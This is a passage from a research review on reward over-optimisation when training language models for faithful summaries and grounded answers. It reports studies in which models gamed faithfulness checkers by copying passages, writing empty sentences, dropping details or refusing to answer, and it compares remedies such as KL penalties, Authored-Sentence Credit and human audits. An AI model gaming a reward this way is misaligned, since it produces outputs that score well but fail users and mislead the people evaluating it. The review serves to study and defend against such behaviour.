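Larger reward models and more training comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, so a developer cannot use their results to calculate how many comparisons would make a given amount of optimisation safe. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

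A penalty on KL divergence slowed the model's movement away from the starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same as without a penalty. The effect was like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their gold model labels every pair consistently, which people do not, so the curves may be tidier than those for real human preferences.

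### Offline losses over-optimise too

Because DPO learns from fixed pairs without a separate reward model, it might seem safe from over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this on the Reddit summaries and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had used. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with three losses. If $m$ is the preferred summary's gain in log-probability over the rejected one, relative to the starting model, the losses for one pair are:

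| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ |
| IPO | $(\beta m-1)^2$ |
| SLiC | $\max(0,1-\beta m)$ |

Unlike the original, this version of SLiC measures changes from the starting model. All three losses allow larger changes when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta=0.1$, SLiC stops increasing $m$ once it reaches 10. IPO also has a target of 10, but it pushes $m$ back down if it goes higher.

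Rafailov and colleagues tried seven values of $\beta$ and used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summaries were better than the reference. For every loss, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. In the runs with the loosest constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was the most resistant to over-optimisation, and its win rate showed little or no decline with the largest model.

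The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is much less certain than the rise and fall.

For DPO and SLiC, the training loss and the share of pairs a model ranked correctly had almost no relation to its win rate, so neither gave useful warning of a decline. A fall in the probability of the preferred summaries was not a reliable warning either, because win rates improved at first as that probability fell and declined only later. DPO's tendency to lower the probability of preferred outputs is therefore not harmful in itself, at least until it goes too far.

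Training on a fixed pool of candidates therefore does not prevent over-optimisation, even though it never directly rewards strange new texts. The model can fit the same comparisons equally well with many different probabilities for texts outside the pool.

Training can also exaggerate a preferred trait beyond what any candidate showed. If the better summaries are usually a little longer, the model may learn to favour length itself. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the change in a summary's log-probability could be explained by its length. Length explained more of the change for small models than for large ones, and more when the constraint on how far the model could move was tight. They suggest that a model with little capacity to change relies on the simplest feature that separates the pairs.

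GPT-4 judged overall quality here, and the labels came from people, not from a faithfulness metric. The experiment shows that offline training can go too far, but not how soon this would happen with entailment scores.

### Reinforcement learning on entailment scores

The effect of pushing harder on a faithfulness score is easier to see in work by Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on XSum, then continued with reinforcement learning. The reward combines the log-probability that an equally large entailment model gives to "the article implies this summary" with a penalty for moving away from the starting model $p_0$:

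$$(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)+\alpha\log\frac{p_0(y|x)}{p_\theta(y|x)}$$

Roit and colleagues trained one version with a weak penalty ($\alpha=0.1$) and one with a stronger one ($\alpha=0.2$). Three people rated each version's summaries of 100 articles, answering yes or no separately on whether each summary was fully supported, salient (covered the main points) and concise. The table gives percentages, except for ROUGE-1 and length.

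| Version | Entailed | ROUGE-1 | Length | Supported | Salient | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 63.9 | 45.3 | 21.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Fine-tuned on entailed references only | 74.5 | 43.8 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| Strong penalty | 83.2 | 44.8 | 20.1 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| Weak penalty | 94.7 | 41.8 | 17.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |
| Human-written references | – | – | – | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |

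The strong penalty kept ROUGE close to its original value, but raters preferred the version with the weak penalty on all three qualities. More optimisation produced better summaries here, so a developer who used ROUGE to decide when to stop would have stopped too soon. The two versions also used different sampling temperatures in training, so the penalty does not explain the whole difference. The paper calculates its margins of error, about five points, as if the three ratings of each summary were independent. This makes the margins somewhat too narrow, but the gains are much larger than five points.

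The entailment model greatly overestimated how many summaries were faithful. It accepted 94.7% of the summaries from the last version, while raters, whom Roit and colleagues had told to reject any slight deviation, accepted 56.6%. Its estimate of the improvement from the fine-tuned model to the weak-penalty version was much closer, with entailment rising by 30.7 points and human approval by 29.3. The two agreed less well for the strong penalty, where the gains were 19.3 and 11.7 points.

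The reward could not detect most of the remaining errors. Of 39 summaries that a majority of raters rejected, 28 contained a small addition such as a name, number or job title, and the entailment model had accepted most of these. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article did not mention his job. Roit and colleagues suspect that the entailment model relied on facts learned in training.

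Some of the improvement came from giving less information. Roit and colleagues followed summaries through training with the strong penalty and examined 60 in which the entailment decision changed, nearly always from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. In 13 it had replaced a specific detail with a vaguer one, as when "have landed in Florida" became "have returned to Earth", and in 16 it had changed the main claim. Raters did not seem to miss the omitted details, perhaps because XSum summaries contain only one sentence and many of the details were wrong.

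The same method failed with a T5 model of 220 million parameters, whose summaries shrank to half the length of the references while their entailment score rose. Under the same settings, summaries from models of 770 million and 11 billion parameters stayed close to their original length. Ye and colleagues similarly report that, in early trials, using metric scores directly as rewards often destroyed a model's ability to summarise unless both the model and the metric were large. They never saw this when they turned the scores into preference pairs.

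### When copying earns a higher score

In Roit's experiment the copying of long passages increased only slightly. Copying was much stronger in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026). They studied question answering from retrieved passages, not summarisation, but their reward, the share of sentences that a checker finds supported, could also be used to train a summariser. They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words taken from the passages, and as written by the model otherwise.

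Suppose an answer has $n_a$ written and $n_c$ copied sentences, and the checker supports a share $s_a$ of the first kind and $s_c$ of the second. If $\rho=n_c/(n_a+n_c)$ is the share copied, the reward is

$$R=\frac{n_a s_a+n_c s_c}{n_a+n_c}=(1-\rho)s_a+\rho s_c=s_a+\rho(s_c-s_a)$$

Whenever copied sentences are supported more often than written ones, a model can raise the reward by increasing $\rho$ alone. Human labels show how large the effect could be. In RAGTruth, the annotated collection on which Lakara and colleagues tested their metric, 12.2% of written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones contain errors. So $s_a$ is 0.878 and $s_c$ is 0.981, and the reward at two levels of copying is

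$$0.878+0.2\times0.103\approx0.899,\qquad 0.878+0.8\times0.103\approx0.960$$

The error rate of the whole answer has fallen from about 10% to 4%, although the model is no better at writing supported sentences. This works well for a reader who wants exact quotations, but a system that only quotes is not producing summaries.

The reward favours copying even before training. Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question from four untrained models. Choosing the answer with the highest reward increased copying for every model and every set of questions. In a calibration pool scored by this reward, the higher-ranked candidates would therefore tend to copy more.

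Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available model with 9 billion parameters, using GRPO, DPO and variants of each. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. One variant adds a KL penalty, and another adds a penalty on copied words. For DPO, they paired answers from the untrained model and marked the one with the higher reward as preferred. In the copy-matched version, the two answers in a pair copy almost equally and differ by at most one sentence in length. "Exact match" is the percentage of known short answers that appear in the response.

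| Training | Reward | Copied words, % | Length, words | Refusals, % | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, copy-matched | 90.4 | 44.9 | 59.7 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

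GRPO nearly maximised the reward but made the answers much less useful. After training, 81% of them consisted entirely of copied sentences. Llama-3.1-8B also earned a high reward with less useful answers, but it hardly copied at all. It wrote sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released.", which scored 99.8 on the reward and 0.5 on exact match.

Each penalty prevented one way of raising the score but left others available. With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but the model refused more than twice as many questions and gave shorter answers. With the copy penalty, it refused 64.5% of questions. A refusal copies nothing, so it gets the maximum score if the checker accepts it as supported. A stronger KL penalty would not solve this, because the formula behind DPO shows that the optimal model under such a penalty still shifts probability towards outputs with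 higher reward, however strong the penalty is.

DPO on a fixed set of answers avoided the collapse but still increased copying by 14.6 percentage points and shortened the answers by a quarter. Matching the pairs for copying reduced that increase to 6.1 points, but it also reduced the gain in reward from 7.5 to 3.3 points. Copying therefore rose by about two points per point of reward in both cases, so the matching seems to have weakened the training more than it changed what the model learned. One reason may be that the checker accepts sentences more often when they stay close to the passages, even if they are not copied. Of the uncopied sentences, it accepted 91.4% of the third most similar to the passages and 74.8% of the third least similar.

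### Giving credit only for written sentences

Part of the trouble with GRPO is that it gives every token in an answer the same weight. A copied sentence becomes more probable if it appears in a high-scoring answer, and a good sentence becomes less probable if it appears in a low-scoring one. GRPO hardly distinguishes copied sentences from supported, informative ones that the model wrote itself. Among the sentences whose probability it would change, it would make 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the supported, informative ones more probable.

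Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately:

1. Give no credit to a copied sentence.
2. Give no credit to a sentence that the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released." in reply to a question about a song.
3. Give the remaining sentences credit according to the checker's probability $p$ that the passages support them. The credit is $1-\ln p/\ln 0.5$ if $p$ is above 0.5, and zero otherwise.
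4. Compare each sentence's credit with the average for all sentences in the eight sampled answers, and divide by the standard deviation.

Suppose the answers contain four sentences in total. One is copied, one is empty, and the checker assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the other two. Their credits are 0, 0, 0.85 and 0.26, and the resulting weights are about −0.80, −0.80, 1.65 and −0.05. Training raises the probability of the sentence scored 0.9 and lowers that of the copied and empty ones. It also slightly lowers the probability of the sentence scored 0.6, because the checker accepts it but its credit is just below the average of the four.

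Pham and colleagues tested four models on five sets of questions, three of which they had not used for training. Gemma-4-31B, a larger language model from a different family, judged whether the passages supported each sentence the models wrote. The table gives averages for Qwen3.5-9B. "Sentence reward" also scores sentences separately, but gives credit for copied and empty ones.

| Training | Errors in written sentences, % | Supported written sentences per answer | Copied words, % | Refusals, % |
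|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.17 | 28.1 | 4.9 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 3.92 | 2.03 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 0.92 | 1.22 | 6.2 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.09 | 2.16 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.87 | 3.04 | 22.2 | 0.2 |

Across all models and question sets, ASC lowered the error rate by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported written sentences by a median of 46%. For Llama-3.1-8B, human annotators checked answers to 250 questions and found 24.8% of written sentences unsupported after ASC training, compared with 33.2% before. In 75 comparisons of whole answers, they preferred ASC 22 times and the untrained model 12 times, a difference that could still be due to chance.

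On each of the other three models, the sentence reward had a lower average error rate than ASC, and on Qwen3.5-4B so did GRPO with a KL penalty. Pham and colleagues exclude results in which a method copies, refuses or writes empty sentences at a rate more than three points above the untrained model's, or writes much shorter answers. Under that rule, ASC came first in 18 of 20 comparisons, but it came first in eight if the allowed increase is ten points. The more robust finding is that ASC reduced errors while the models wrote more, which the other methods rarely did.

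ASC also has clear drawbacks. It almost stopped Qwen3.5-9B from refusing, even when the passages did not contain an answer. On questions that the untrained models had rightly refused, the judge usually preferred the refusal. Close paraphrases count as written, although the models did not learn to produce more of them. Pham and colleagues trained no model larger than 9 billion parameters and did only one training run of each competing method. Summarisation would also need a different test for empty sentences, because there is no question to check them against.

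Refusals may need their own reward. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, prove for an idealised model that minimising false answers alone eventually leads it to refuse everything, while maximising correct answers leads it never to refuse. Their reward for questions that require several reasoning steps depends on the starting model's rate of correct answers, $x_0$, and of false ones, $y_0$. A correct response scores $y_0$, a wrong refusal scores 0, and a false answer scores $-x_0$. If the starting model is right 60% of the time and wrong 30%, answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right is above two thirds. They also check each reasoning step against the evidence. They report that false answers fell by 4.7 percentage points on average compared with earlier methods, while correct answers rose by 1.6.

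### How often the checkers are right

Current checkers are better than chance but make many mistakes. Pham and colleagues compared two of them with human labels on part of RAGTruth. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck that supplied their reward had a balanced accuracy of 75%, and the Gemma judge reached 81%. Wan and colleagues had found only 63–64% on long summaries. The later models may be better, but the task was also easier because the summaries were checked against a few short passages instead of long documents.

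Even a checker that correctly classifies 75% of supported sentences and 75% of unsupported ones raises many false alarms when errors are rare. If 5% of 1,000 sentences are unsupported, it will detect about 38 of the 50 errors and wrongly reject about 238 of the other 950 sentences, so only 14% of its rejections are correct. If training reduces the error rate to 1%, that share falls to 3%, so training depends more on the checker's mistakes as the model improves.

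Tests with artificial errors can hide this problem. When Pham and colleagues replaced one supported sentence in an answer with an unsupported one, Gemma preferred the intact answer 99.3% of the time, compared with 81% on real errors. Its probabilities were also of little use. They were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the rule that agreed best with people counted a sentence as an error only if Gemma gave "Yes" a probability below $3.5\times10^{-10}$.

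Disagreement between human raters limits what such comparisons can measure. Roit's three raters were unanimous in only 60% of cases when judging whether a summary was supported. Pham's two annotators, who labelled individual sentences, reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.65.

### Which safeguards work

Evaluating a model on a metric not used in training can reveal that it has exploited the quirks of one scorer. Ye and colleagues' models passed this check on both FactCC and AlignScore. But the Qwen model that copied nearly three quarters of its words also passed such a test. A checker that Pham and colleagues had kept out of training accepted 96.1% of the few sentences the model still wrote, up from 82.5%. It accepted 99.8% of Llama's empty sentences. A second faithfulness metric cannot reveal that a model has stopped giving useful answers, but exact match did, because it measures something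 that the reward does not.

Requiring several metrics to agree is better supported as a way to choose training data. Ye and colleagues trained four models on two datasets with two kinds of pairs. With labels from a single metric, AlignScore ended below its starting value in 13 of 32 runs. With labels from both metrics, it rose in all 16 runs, even without the filter that removes cases where the metrics disagree. Some of these gains were only 0.1 or 0.2 points, and the two metrics may still share a bias.

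Measuring length and copying is useful, but penalising them can cause other problems. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO and still found over-optimisation, possibly worse than without the penalty. Pham's copy penalty led to refusals. A developer who penalises one shortcut therefore has to keep measuring the others.

Stopping early helps only if a separate measure of quality, checked on several saved versions of the model, shows when to stop. Rafailov's best models had trained on a quarter of the data, but the training loss did not identify them. In Pham's GRPO run, the answers had already become shorter within the first quarter of training, while Roit's best summaries came from the version that had moved furthest from its starting point.

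Human audits provide the strongest evidence because people can notice failures that no metric was designed to measure. Roit and colleagues needed only 100 articles to discover that their entailment model was accepting many unsupported summaries. Detecting smaller changes requires larger audits, and Pham's annotators judged 500 sentences to establish that errors had fallen by 8.4 percentage points.
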